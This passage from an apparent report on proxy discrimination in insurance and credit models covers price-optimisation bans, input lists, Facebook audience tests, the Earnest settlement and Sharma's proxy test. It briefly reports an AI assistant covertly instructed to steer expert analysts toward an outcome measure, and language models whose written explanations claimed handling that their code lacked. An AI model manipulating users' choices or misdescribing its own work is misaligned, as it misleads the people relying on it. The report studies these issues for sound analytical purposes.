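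The bans on price optimisation are a useful precedent because they forbid certain inferences regardless of which data an insurer draws them from. An NAIC task force, quoted by the Consumer Federation of America (2018), listed four practices that conflict with state rating laws: setting rates using a customer's sensitivity to price, propensity to shop around, or propensity to ask questions or complain, and adjusting an individual's rate according to the chance of keeping that customer. At least 18 states and the District of Columbia expressly ban price optimisation, according to Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026). Michigan allows data analytics in ratemaking as long as the method doesn't rest on willingness to pay, and requires an attestation from insurers that file rates, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Michigan warns price optimization is not permitted* (2024).

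Profit is a less clear target than claims or willingness to pay, because a lender's profit on a loan depends on both whether the borrower defaults and how high a rate the borrower will accept. Training a model on profit therefore rewards it for finding people who don't compare offers. A lender could instead predict default and add its margin openly, which would let it permit inferences about default and forbid inferences about what rate a borrower will accept.

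The target also needs a justification. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Accountability*, take this requirement from *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which a US prison system used minimum height and weight to select guards. The Supreme Court accepted that the job might require strength, but it rejected height and weight because the prison system had not shown how they related to the strength required. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that a firm must defend its target first and its inputs separately, and that accuracy alone is not a defence. They treat creditworthiness as a legitimate target for lenders.

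A target that seems reasonable can still measure the wrong thing. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a widely used US healthcare model that predicted spending as a measure of patients' need for care. Its spending predictions seemed equally accurate for Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Similarly, an insurer that predicts claims paid should check whether its staff settle claims the same way for every group.

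Past decisions can distort the target too. A borrower may default partly because a lender charged a high rate, so a model trained on that record mixes the borrower's risk with the effect of the rate. Zhang and Coston call this problem decision dependency. They asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. The code was supposed to predict what would happen without an intervention. Without guidance, the six older models never wrote code that did this for child welfare or healthcare. The five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt stated the target, the assumption needed to estimate it and the procedure, the success rate was 99–100%.

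The newer models did nearly as well when given only a description of the intervention and the intended use, so a specification may eventually not need to prescribe the procedure. But a human analyst may not catch a badly chosen target. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI assistant had been randomly instructed to favour.

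### Permitted, test-only and forbidden inferences

Use privacy is a more exact version of the idea of restricting inferences while leaving the data in place. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) apply their measures of association and influence to this problem in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*. Their ideal is a system that can "simulate ignorance" of protected facts, even if it holds data that would reveal them.

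In the main example from Datta and colleagues, a financial firm predicts which people have high incomes and doesn't want to rely on marital status. They left marital status out of the census data, but the model used relationship status as a substitute. When they removed that too and retrained the model, it combined age, sex and capital losses into a new proxy for marital status, which exceeded thresholds of 0.1 for both association and influence. A specification that named only marital status and relationship status would have missed this proxy.

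Datta and colleagues don't want to forbid every proxy, and leave each decision to a human judge they call a normative oracle. When they looked for proxies for health in a model for targeting credit card advertisements, they found one that used income, which they considered justifiable because income matters for credit. Another test, on the number of children in a family, gave larger families worse outcomes, which they thought might be inappropriate. The measurements can't distinguish a justifiable use from an inappropriate one.

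A firm could make many of these judgments before training by listing which inferences are permitted, for example income, and giving the reason for each. Otherwise the judge decides after seeing how much accuracy the firm would lose, which makes it harder to refuse an inference. The firm would still need a judge for proxies that nobody expected.

The test-only list exists because anyone looking for a proxy for a protected characteristic has to know or estimate that characteristic. Datta and colleagues defend such estimates by arguing that an auditor uses them for a different purpose. That defense holds only if the purposes are separate in practice, so the specification should identify who holds the estimates and deny access to the people who set prices.

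Wachter and Mittelstadt supply questions to ask about each permitted inference. Under the right they propose, before using a high-risk inference at scale, a firm would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are reliable. An inference is high-risk if it damages privacy or reputation, or if it is hard to verify and affects an important decision. The firm would also have to disclose how much it relies on proxies for sensitive characteristics. People could contest an inference, but the firm wouldn't have to change it.

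This is a proposal for new law, but Germany once had something similar for credit scoring. From 2010, section 28b of its data protection act required sound methods and relevant data, and barred predictions that relied solely on a person's address. If a lender used the address with other data, it had to tell the person and document that it had done so. The rule is no longer in force. The ban on relying solely on an address was weak, since adding almost any other input would have satisfied it.

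### What happens when the lists are silent

A model may draw an inference that isn't on the list of forbidden ones, however long that list is. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why by comparing contracts with the objectives that people give AI systems. A complete contract would specify what follows from every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are almost never complete, because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting costs money, and some terms depend on facts that no court could verify. Parties may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to know more later.

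All of these reasons apply to an insurer. Its staff could spend months on a list that includes race, sex and genetic status and still omit pregnancy or a recent bereavement, both of which a model might infer from claim notes.

Incomplete contracts work fairly well between people because law and custom fill the gaps. A worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes will still walk around a vase, since both sides understand that the contract implicitly covers breakages. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust approach to AI alignment will also need to draw on norms from outside the stated objective. An ordinary pricing model can't draw on such norms, so its reviewers have to, and the specification has to define when they do.

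The rule for unlisted cases therefore matters more than any single entry. If the insurer permits whatever it hasn't forbidden, silence works as permission again. The opposite rule would be unworkable if taken literally, because almost every step in a decision tree says something about the customer that nobody has listed. (Lists of inputs pose the same choice in an easier form, since someone can at least count the columns.)

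A workable compromise is to forbid any unlisted inference about a legally protected characteristic, and to suspend any other unlisted inference that noticeably affects prices until someone has reviewed it. Reviewers can ignore the rest. They add each decision to the lists, so the specification improves with use.

Someone must have the authority to make these decisions. In the economic theory Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, authority should go to the party whose unspecified choices matter most to joint profit. For a pricing model, that might well be the modelling team. But joint profit covers only the parties to the contract, and the customers whose traits the model infers had no part in writing the specification. This is a reason to include someone from outside the team. Sloan and Warner (2019), in *The Proxy Problem*, would go further and give a federal agency a role in regulating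 proxies.

### A specification for the insurer

The insurer with the occupation flag might fill in each part as follows for its car insurance. The whole example is invented, including the dollar limit.

| Part | The insurer's entry | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Setting yearly premiums for one product in one state; no use in claims handling or marketing | Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier |
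| Target | Claim cost over the policy year, because state law ties prices to expected losses | Bartlett and colleagues |
| Permitted in pricing | Expected claim cost, yearly mileage, and the occupation's own effect on claims, each with a written reason | Ramadan and colleagues; Wachter and Mittelstadt |
| Permitted only for testing | The value of A for customers who answer a voluntary survey; pricing staff can't see it | Datta and colleagues |
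| Forbidden | Any estimate of A, from any data; willingness to pay; propensity to shop around or complain | Datta and colleagues; the NAIC task force |
| Definition of a proxy | An input or combination that is useful at least partly because of its link to A | Prince and Schwarcz |
| Threshold | Proxy effects may add at most $10 to the difference between the groups' average prices | Combines published ideas |
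| Evidence | Results of fitting claim costs with and without A, on records kept out of training, after each retraining | The omitted-variable test |
| Exceptions | A lawyer, an actuary and an outside member decide together, in writing, for one year at a time | Extends the oracle of Datta and colleagues |
| Unlisted inferences | Forbidden if they concern a legally protected characteristic; otherwise suspended until review if they change anyone's price by more than $10 | No direct model |

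The current model fails because the flag's proxy effect adds $72 to the difference between the groups' average prices. To meet the $10 limit, the insurer would have to cut the flag's weight from $220 to about $117.

Suppose the insurer cuts the weight to $100, the occupation's own effect. Prices become $600 with the flag and $500 without it, and still average $550. But flagged customers cost $660 on average, so the insurer undercharges them by $60 and overcharges everyone else by the same amount. A competitor could win over the overcharged customers. A regulator who compares prices only with expected losses might call the new prices unfairly discriminatory, so the insurer should settle whether they are allowed before adopting the limit.

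Alternatively, the insurer could buy odometer readings. If mileage explains the whole effect of A, the model then passes, even though the difference between the groups' average prices rises to $260. The specification allows this because it limits only inferences, not outcomes. An insurer that also wants to limit the difference in prices needs to add another clause.

The threshold applies to all inputs together because many small effects can add up to a large difference in price. Suppose the insurer replaced the flag with two hundred minor facts, each true of 60% of customers with A = 1 and 40% of the others. Within each group, the facts are unrelated to each other, to occupation and to claims. A linear model would give each fact a weight of about $6. Each would pass a limit of $10 per input, but together they would add about $232 to the difference between the groups' average prices.

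### Whether anyone can check it

A sceptic could say, with some justification, that a written ban on an inference is useless if the model is too complex for anyone to see what it infers. Datta and colleagues' detection method needs the model's code, and they leave deep learning to future work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also list unverifiable terms among the standard reasons why contracts stay incomplete.

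But the insurer's ban concerns prices, which the insurer can check without understanding the model. It can fit a second model to claim costs using the same inputs plus A, then calculate each price with A set to its average value for every customer. Pope and Sydnor proposed this method for setting prices, but it also works as a benchmark. In the occupation example, the benchmark prices are $500 and $600, and the groups' average prices differ by $60. Under the opaque model, the groups' average prices differ by $132. The remaining $72 is the proxy effect, and finding it required only the opaque model's outputs and a sample of customers whose A is known.

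The check depends on how well the second model fits, and it can miss two proxy effects that cancel each other on average, as in the earlier example of the bank that balanced its loan offers across zip codes. A firm that also wants to forbid such canceling effects has to examine the model's internal workings.

Tools for doing so are improving, at least for credit models. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) found that some explanation techniques gave reliable information about key aspects of a model's behaviour, though none was best for every task. The most effective ways of reducing disparities didn't depend on explaining the model first. Automated searches through many alternative models found some that were more accurate and had smaller disparities than the models produced by removing or adjusting individual inputs. This only partly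 answers the sceptic, because a smaller disparity doesn't prove that a model infers less about anyone, and in the odometer example disparity and inference move in opposite directions.

A written explanation from whoever built the model is even weaker evidence. In Zhang and Coston's experiment, when the newer language models worked on the child-welfare task without guidance, 57% of their responses acknowledged decision dependency in the text but did not handle it in the code. A reviewer should therefore ask for test results. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes teams that write requirements for language-model systems as tests and run them throughout the system's life. The insurer could do the same with its $10 limit.

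Incentives are another reason to make the ban measurable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economic research showing that strong rewards for a measurable task draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. If an insurer judges its modellers on accuracy and merely asks them to avoid forbidden inferences, they will probably prioritise accuracy.

Some models will remain impossible to check well enough, for example because the insurer can't learn A for any sample of customers. The specification should include a rule for these cases in advance. A strict rule would bar the insurer from using any model for which it can't produce the required evidence. This would push it towards simpler models with fewer inputs, which would be somewhat less accurate. The committee could still grant an exception if it put its reasons in writing.

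## Choosing and screening the inputs

The car insurer's specification forbids estimating the protected characteristic A from any data. The ban is easiest to keep if the model never receives data that would allow such an estimate. The insurer can screen inputs with a forbidden list, which bars named inputs and allows the rest, or an approved list, which allows only named inputs.

Under a forbidden list, the life insurer's model may use an input nobody had thought about, such as membership of the BRCA Facebook group, until someone notices and bars it, whereas an approved list excludes that input until someone argues for adding it. Prince and Schwarcz class a ban on obvious proxies as an ineffective remedy for proxy discrimination, and an approved list, which they call "flipping the default", as a potentially effective one.

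### Two approved lists in US insurance

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 (ACA) lets insurers vary the premiums of individual and small-group health plans by only four factors: age, tobacco use, where the customer lives, and whether the plan covers one person or a family. Insurers may charge the oldest adults at most three times as much as the youngest, and tobacco users at most one and a half times as much as other people. They may not price these plans by sex. According to *Gendered Market Devices* (2024), no federal statute regulated insurers' rating practices in any segment of the business before the Act.

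The list blocks proxies by allowing a model very few inputs. Every 45-year-old non-smoker who buys the same individual plan in the same area pays the same price, so an insurer cannot charge one of them more because of a shopping history that suggests diabetes. Some proxy effects remain, because older people are more likely to have diabetes and an area's average price may partly reflect who lives there. For age, the cap limits how much such effects can change the price.

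California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, takes a looser approach to car insurance. Insurers must base rates on a driver's safety record, yearly mileage and years of driving experience, in decreasing order of importance. They may add other factors that the state's insurance commissioner has approved as substantially related to the risk of loss, but these must count for less. Credit history isn't an approved factor, so Californian drivers don't face the question of whether it stands in for race or income. The ranking also prevents an approved factor that acts as a proxy, such as where a driver keeps the car, from dominating the price.

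How well an approved list works depends on the judgments behind it. Sex was one of California's optional factors until the state removed it, effective 2019, and *Gendered Market Devices* notes that only a handful of other states had done the same. Insurers couldn't then replace sex with web browsing or shopping data, and could only change the weights on inputs the state had already examined. Those inputs can still reveal a good deal about a driver. Years of driving experience, for example, closely tracks age.

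### What an approved list costs

The first drawback of an approved list is lower accuracy. If the car insurer's list contained nothing related to occupation or to A, the insurer would have to charge everyone $550, the average cost. The 40% of customers who cost $400 would overpay by $150, and the 40% who cost $700 would underpay by the same amount.

If cover is voluntary, the overcharged customers may leave, which economists call adverse selection. Without the $400 customers, the average cost of those who remain is $650, so the insurer has to raise its price to match. That price may then drive out the customers who cost $500. The problem is more serious for health insurance than for car insurance, which most drivers must buy. An insurer that adopts a short list voluntarily may also lose the $400 customers to competitors that use the barred inputs to offer them a better price, which can't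 happen if a state imposes the list on every insurer.

A pricing rule also leaves an insurer with a reason to avoid expensive customers, since the insurer can't charge them more. It can design a plan with poor coverage of the drugs for a costly illness, so that people who have the illness choose a competitor, or it can advertise where healthy people are likely to look. A list of rating factors applies to neither practice, and an inference that the list keeps out of the pricing model may reappear in the model used to target advertisements.

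### Facebook's advertising audiences

Facebook let advertisers upload a list of people and built a larger "Lookalike" audience of users who resembled them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued the company in 2018 over discriminatory housing advertisements. In the 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to change the tool for advertisements about housing, credit and jobs. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, could not use a user's age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code or the profile field "interested in". It could use country, region, profession and field of study.

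The settlement had a forbidden list and an approved list, but they covered only the fields of a user's profile. Facebook said the new tool looked for "similarities in online behavior and activity", which neither list limited.

In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested whether the change made a difference. They used public voter records to build source audiences of 10,000 people with a known make-up, had Facebook create a Lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience from each, and ran the same advertisement for Google's search engine to both. When the source audience contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people reached through the Lookalike audience and 91.2% of those reached through the Special Ad audience. When it contained only men, men made up over 99% and over 95%, respectively.

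Age hardly differed either. A source audience of 18- to 24-year-olds produced an average age of about 22 with both tools.

Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so Sapiezynski and colleagues used its estimates of audience size to work out how many voters of known race each audience contained. The Special Ad audience built from Black voters contained 62.3% of a large list of Black voters and 12.3% of a similar list of white voters. For the Lookalike audience, the figures were 61.0% and 16.0%. By the ratio of those percentages, the restricted Special Ad tool produced the more skewed audience, but in a repeat with 20 source audiences of each race, its audiences were slightly less skewed than Lookalike's. Most people in these audiences did not appear in the voter lists, so the racial results are only suggestive.

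Inferring sex was unusually useful for the tool's task in these experiments. If everyone in the source audience is a woman, sex is what its members have in common, whereas inferring sex is much less useful for predicting loan defaults. The tool also selected only the most similar 1% of US users, so it could be limited to people whose sex was easy to infer. The results are better evidence that sex can be inferred from Facebook's remaining data than that an average credit model would infer it.

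A more realistic test used Facebook's own employees as the source audience, as an employer might when looking for similar recruits. Men made up 88% of the people reached by a job advertisement sent to the resulting Special Ad audience, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. An advertisement with tips on building credit, sent to the employee-based audience, also reached mostly men aged 25 to 34.

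Facebook also predicts which members of an audience will find an advertisement relevant, and this would have remained a source of skew even with a perfect audience tool. Sapiezynski and colleagues advertised supermarket jobs and jobs in artificial intelligence to the same roughly balanced audience. Women made up 72% of the people who saw the supermarket advertisement, and men made up 66% of those who saw the one for artificial intelligence. The researchers attribute the results to how such systems work and do not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement.

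The next settlement, reached in June 2022, relied less on lists. Facebook's parent company stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing advertisements and built a system to reduce racial and other disparities in who sees them, according to the US Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* says a court was to review compliance until 27 June 2026. The system had numerical targets for its results, which are easier to check than the similarity of two lists of users.

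### British car insurance without sex

The *Test-Achats* ruling created a larger natural experiment in Europe. Clifford Chance's *Client briefing on Test-Achats case judgment* (2011) explains that insurers had to stop varying premiums by sex from 21 December 2012. According to the economics consultancy Oxera, sex had been the most important rating factor after age for some UK products, so insurers lost a lot of information at once.

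Prices initially converged. Uswitch's *One month on from EU gender ruling and young women pay the price* (2013) reported that, a month after the change, average premiums had risen 8% for women and fallen 6% for men. The gap had shrunk from 14% to 2%. Women aged 17 and 18 paid 50% more than before.

Another comparison site, Comparethemarket, has very different figures. In January 2013, men paid an average of £591.70 and women £493.88, a difference of almost 20%. By the summer of 2017 the averages were £821 and £649, according to *Men pay 27% more for car insurance despite EU gender rules*. The two sites' figures for January 2013 differ too much for either to be a reliable measure of the gap's size, but the widening within Comparethemarket's own figures is harder to dismiss.

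A widening gap still doesn't show that insurers found proxies for sex. Men may drive further, own more powerful cars or have more convictions, and insurers may have become better at measuring these differences. Better data can widen a gap while removing a proxy effect, as the odometer readings did. Simple averages can't distinguish better measurement from insurers inferring sex from other inputs.

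Occupation was an obvious possible proxy for sex. The law firm Pinsent Masons warned insurers that giving it more weight could be indirect discrimination. For example, if builders paid more because they crashed more often, the higher price would mainly affect men. The firm thought that using a direct stand-in for sex, such as shoe size, would also be unlawful.

The credit-rating agency Fitch disagreed that occupation was a proxy, as reported in Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*. Fitch pointed to a 2011 survey in which harbour pilots, who are mostly men, received lower quotes than state-enrolled nurses, who are mostly women. Owners of mobile discos paid the most, plausibly because they drive late at night, when fatal accidents are more common.

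These examples support the claim that occupation has an effect of its own. But insurers could still use sex in 2011, so they didn't need a proxy for it. For the occupation flag, Fitch's survey is therefore evidence about the $100 that the occupation itself adds to costs. Evidence about the other $120, the proxy effect, would have to come from quotes given before and after December 2012 to otherwise identical drivers in mostly male and mostly female jobs.

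### An input that nobody had barred

The student lender Earnest, which settled with Massachusetts in 2025, illustrates the opposite problem. Its model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, a college default rate from the US Department of Education. The rate was not on any list of forbidden inputs, and it might seem reasonable for a lender to consider.

People, not a machine learning algorithm, chose this input. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, which sets out the allegations and the settlement, describes the original model as a scorecard whose variables and weights people chose because they expected them to predict default. Earnest used the rate until September 2017. It denies the allegations, and the settlement is not an admission.

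The state alleged disparate impact, so it didn't need to show that the rate was a proxy for race. Under Prince and Schwarcz's "in part" definition, the rate would be a proxy if it became less predictive once a model included each applicant's race. Whether or not it is a proxy, a college's average penalizes applicants for the record of other people who attended.

Earnest's policy required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new underwriting criterion met the company's fair-lending policy. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the officer never received any such certificate.

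Besides paying the $2.5 million, Earnest agreed to:

- keep the Cohort Default Rate and school rank out of all current and future models;
- test its underwriting models for fair lending every year, and again after events such as a model update;
- keep an inventory of its models, including their training data and test results;
- stop automatically rejecting non-citizens without a green card, and make sure that no model reproduces that rule;
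- never ask applicants for access to their social media accounts.

The clause on green cards forbids a model to reproduce the old rule by any means, while the clause on college default rates bars only two inputs. A model given the name of an applicant's college could still learn much the same information about default rates from its own repayment records. The yearly tests might catch this if it harmed a protected group.

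Removing an input also doesn't remove its influence on past decisions. The state alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. If the training records included decisions from before September 2017, the new model could have learned to penalise the same colleges without receiving their default rates. Anyone who bars an input should check whether it influenced the target the model is trained to predict.

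### Green, yellow and red

Most lenders have too many candidate inputs to debate each at length. In 2026 research by Emily Black and colleagues, practitioners said that institutions often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables", roughly for low, medium and high risk. Staff sort the inputs using a mixture of judgment and improvised statistics, and complain that regulators have given them no concrete thresholds.

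*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) quotes this research and proposes a standard test of proxy capacity, meaning how well an input reveals a protected characteristic. The test uses an input's most revealing values instead of averaging over all of them. Sharma works at the online lender Upstart, which funded Sharma's research and has patents pending on some of the methods.

For each value or range of values, the tester calculates what share of the people with it belong to the protected group. The test flags the input if any of these shares reaches a threshold T:

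T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B, the Bayes factor, is the strength of evidence the tester demands. A value four times as common among members of the group as among other people provides evidence of strength 4. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of membership before seeing the value, π/(1 − π), by the strength of the evidence. T is the resulting odds expressed as a share.

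Sharma keeps B constant and lets the threshold T vary with the group's share of applicants. A fixed threshold, such as 95%, would be simpler but would treat groups very differently. Reaching 95% requires evidence of strength 19 for a group that makes up half of all applicants, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, so hardly any input could count as a proxy for membership of the smaller group. With B at 19, T is 95% for the larger group and about 37% for the smaller one.

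The tester also has to divide numerical inputs into ranges, for example ten of equal size. Narrow ranges make it easier to detect small concentrations of a group but also produce more false alarms, because a range with few records can have a high share of the group by chance. Sharma recommends comparing T with a cautious lower estimate of each share.

### Local pockets and average associations

Sharma compares the test with several common measures, including correlation and mutual information (how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another). The comparison uses 10,000 simulated records and a group that makes up 20% of the population. One input rises steadily with the chance of belonging to the group. Another has a concentration of group members in the middle of its range. A third is a yes-or-no value that is "yes" for only 1% of people.

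In the simulated records below, the evidence in each input's most revealing region is set at 40, about twice the 19 required for the test. The threshold was a share of 0.83.

| Simulated input | Highest group share | Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.263 |
| Pocket in the middle | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.126 |
| Rare value | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.012 |

The new test flags all three inputs. Correlation almost entirely misses the pocket because the group share is low on both sides of it, and mutual information is very small for the rare value. No single threshold for either measure would give the same result for all three.

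The older measures are still valid. A value that only 1% of people have reveals little about the population as a whole, so it has little effect on average prices. Suppose that the value is evidence of strength 19 that A = 1, that 20% of customers have A = 1, and that A adds $200 to a customer's cost. A blind model with only this input would charge customers with the rare value about $126 extra because of A, but the two groups' average prices would differ by only about $5. The insurer's specification would allow this because it limits the difference in averages to $10. A firm needs both a local test, to find the few people who pay the extra $126, and an average, to measure how much the proxy matters overall.

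On the census data that Datta and colleagues and Weerts and colleagues also used, Sharma's test with B at 19 flags "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. It also flags work in private household service, where 94% of the people recorded are women. It flags several countries of birth as proxies for race, including Jamaica, Haiti, China and Vietnam. Mutual information is less useful here because being born in the United States scores higher for the "Asian-Pacific Islander" group than being born in any of the flagged countries, although only 1% of people born in the United States belong to that group.

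The test flags birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the census category "other" race. Only about 20% of people born there are in that category, but that is far higher than the 0.8% in the data overall. Birthplace therefore carries information about race, but whether it should be on the red list is a separate question.

### Screening the occupation flag

In the running insurance example, half the customers have A = 1, and 80% of the customers with the occupation flag belong to that half. The flag is therefore four times as common among customers with A = 1 as among the others. It passes when B is 19, which sets the threshold at 0.95, but fails when B is 3, which sets the threshold at 0.75. Sharma uses both values as illustrations and leaves the choice of B to the firm.

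The flag has a proxy effect of $120 at either threshold. The test can't detect this because it doesn't use claims data and so can't measure how much A would add to the prediction.

Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* describes a screen that measures how well an input predicts default or early repayment, first among all applicants and then within a demographic group. An input that loses most of its predictive power within the group is suspected of being a proxy. For example, people called James or Mary might repay less often than people called Michael or Jessica, but only because the first two names were popular in the 1950s and the other two in the 1990s. Among people of the same age, the names would not help predict repayment.

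The table applies both screens to inputs from the insurance example and shows how far they can disagree. Its fourth column gives the share of an input's association with claims that remains within each group, a simple version of Upstart's measure.

| Input | Strength of evidence about A | Sharma's test at B = 3 | Association left within groups | Proxy effect in the blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
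| Occupation flag | 4 | Flagged | 45% | $120 |
| Occupation flag, once the model has mileage | 4 | Flagged | 45% | $0 |
| High mileage | 9 | Flagged | 84% | $0 |
| Shopping habit, after the insurer drops the flag | 2.3 | Passes | 0% | $80 |
| One of two hundred minor facts | 1.5 | Passes | 0% | About $6 |

At B = 3, the test flags mileage, the input that removes the proxy effect from the occupation flag. An insurer that followed the result would drop mileage, its best remedy, and keep the shopping habit, which has no effect on claims and predicts them only through its link with A. Upstart's screen correctly keeps mileage and drops the shopping habit.

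But this screen also has a weakness, because it scores each input without regard to the rest of the model. In the second row, the model has mileage, so the occupation flag's whole weight reflects the occupation itself, yet the flag's score hasn't changed. Upstart presents the screen's independence from the model as an advantage, because the screen can find proxies that a model isn't using yet but might learn to use after retraining.

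Sharma objects that a test based on outcomes determines an input's status for only one prediction task and ignores the input's overall relationship with the group. The first point is inconvenient for a company that wants one list for all its models. But how much an input acts as a proxy does depend on the task. When the insurer predicted renewals instead of claims, the same occupation flag contributed only a proxy effect. A list has to name the prediction target to record that difference.

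The choice of B also needs a reason. Sharma suggests basing it on the evidence carried by inputs that a firm has already reviewed and accepted, such as credit scores. The low-score flag in the earlier lending example was twice as common among applicants with A = 1, so its strength is 2. A lender that accepted the flag could set B slightly above 2. This would make the lender's decisions consistent, but it would also carry forward anything wrong with accepting the credit score. For example, if past housing discrimination explains part of the score's link with race, B would reflect that discrimination too.

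Sharma's test is probably most useful for deciding which inputs to study more closely. A firm could set B low, accept a long yellow list, and apply the omitted-variable test to every input on it before removing any. With B at 19, the test would mainly find inputs such as "husband" that nearly identify the protected characteristic directly, so it would be reasonable to use that setting to fill the red list.

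### Screening with estimated groups

Like many lenders, Upstart doesn't know its applicants' race. It estimates demographic attributes with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address.

Such estimates make inputs look less revealing than they are. Suppose the insurer estimates A by giving every customer with A = 1 a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. The occupation flag's true group share of 0.80 would then appear to be (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74. At B = 3 the threshold is 0.75, so the flag would pass only because the estimates are imprecise. Sharma corrects for this by applying the same calculation to the threshold, which lowers it to 0.70, so the flag fails again.

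The correction assumes that the errors in the race estimates are unrelated to the input. This is false for zip codes if the lender estimated race partly from addresses. To screen zip code properly, a lender would need a sample of applicants whose race it knows, and it needs such a sample in any case to check how accurate its estimates are.

### Adjusting an input instead of removing it

When an input fails a test, a firm usually drops it and loses any legitimate information it contains. Sharma proposes adjusting the input instead. A second model, the adjuster, calculates a correction for each applicant from the other inputs and adds it to the flagged input. Training rewards the adjuster for lowering the highest group share and penalises large corrections. The adjuster uses group membership only during training, and the lending model receives the adjusted input in place of the original.

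In simulations, every flagged input passed the test after adjustment. When the original input was strongly predictive, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy the firm would have lost by removing the original.

A second experiment used 2018 census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. At B = 3, the test flagged education as a proxy for the census category "some other race", because the category made up 29% of people without a high-school diploma and about 12% of the whole sample. One adjustment cut the highest share from 29% to 16% while preserving about three quarters of education's contribution to accuracy. Adding random noise until the share fell to a similar level eliminated that contribution.

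These results are less reassuring than they look, because a flexible enough lending model could undo the adjustment. The adjuster calculates its correction from inputs that the model also receives, so the model could calculate the same correction and reverse it. For example, if an applicant has 20 years of credit history and the adjuster subtracts 6 because of the applicant's other accounts, the model receives the number 14 along with those accounts, so it could add the 6 back. The adjusted input and the other inputs together contain exactly as much information about the protected group as before.

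In practice a model might not undo the correction completely, particularly if the model is simple or has little training data. But the adjuster's success on the test can't show whether the model does so. Sharma claims only that adjustment stops a single input from concentrating information about a group, and acknowledges that several inputs that each pass the test can still reveal the group when combined.

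### Combinations that pass one input at a time

This happens easily in the insurance example. Suppose the insurer screens its inputs with B at 3. It drops the occupation flag, whose group share is 0.80, and keeps the shopping habit, whose share is 0.70. After retraining, the habit's weight nearly doubles, as before. The screen worked as designed, but the proxy effect moved to an input that passed it.

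The two hundred minor facts are harder still to screen. Each has a strength of 1.5, so it would pass at any threshold a firm is likely to choose. But a customer for whom nine of ten such facts are true has a 96% chance of having A = 1, which exceeds even the threshold for B = 19.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because if the insurer lowered B until the minor facts failed, it would also lose mileage, the occupation flag and almost everything else that helps predict claims.

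The insurer could instead screen the inputs together. It would train a separate model to predict A from all of them, treat that model's estimate as a single input, and apply Sharma's test to it. This would show how well the minor facts predict A together, and would also detect pairs, such as a first name and a country, that reveal sex only in combination. But most large datasets would fail, since their inputs jointly reveal age, sex or race quite well, and the result wouldn't show which input to drop. An insurer whose data fail can cut them to a handful of inputs, as the Affordable Care Act requires for health premiums, or keep the data and control what the model learns from them.

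## Training and selecting the model

An insurer that keeps a rich dataset can still control what its model learns from it. The main method is, counterintuitively, to give the model the protected characteristic during training. The car insurer's specification used this method as a benchmark for checking an opaque model's prices, but an insurer can also use it to set prices.

### Averaging the characteristic out

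Pope and Sydnor's method has two steps. The insurer first trains an aware model, which recovers the true relationship, cost = 400 + 100X + 200A, so the occupation flag's weight falls from 220 to 100. The insurer then sets prices by entering the population average of A, 0.5, for every customer. The price becomes 500 + 100X, which is $600 with the flag and $500 without it. Two customers who differ only in A pay the same, and no price depends on a guess at anyone's A.

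The insurer can't just delete the term 200A after training, because prices would then be $500 and $400, and it would collect an average of $450 per customer against an average cost of $550. Prince and Schwarcz give the same reason, in general terms, for keeping the characteristic in the final model but assigning everyone its average.

Pope and Sydnor illustrated the method with data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which US states use to decide which unemployed people to refer for help. The insurance example compares the method's accuracy with that of a ban on the flag. In the table, the typical error is the root-mean-square difference between a customer's price and expected cost.

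| Model | Price with flag | Price without flag | Average price, A = 1 | Average price, A = 0 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | $700 or $500, depending on A | $600 or $400, depending on A | $680 | $420 | $0 |
| Blind | $660 | $440 | $616 | $484 | $80 |
| Corrected | $600 | $500 | $580 | $520 | $100 |
| Blind, flag removed | $550 | $550 | $550 | $550 | $136 |

The corrected prices still differ by $60 between the groups because the occupation itself affects costs. An insurer that wanted equal average prices would do better to remove the flag and accept the larger error.

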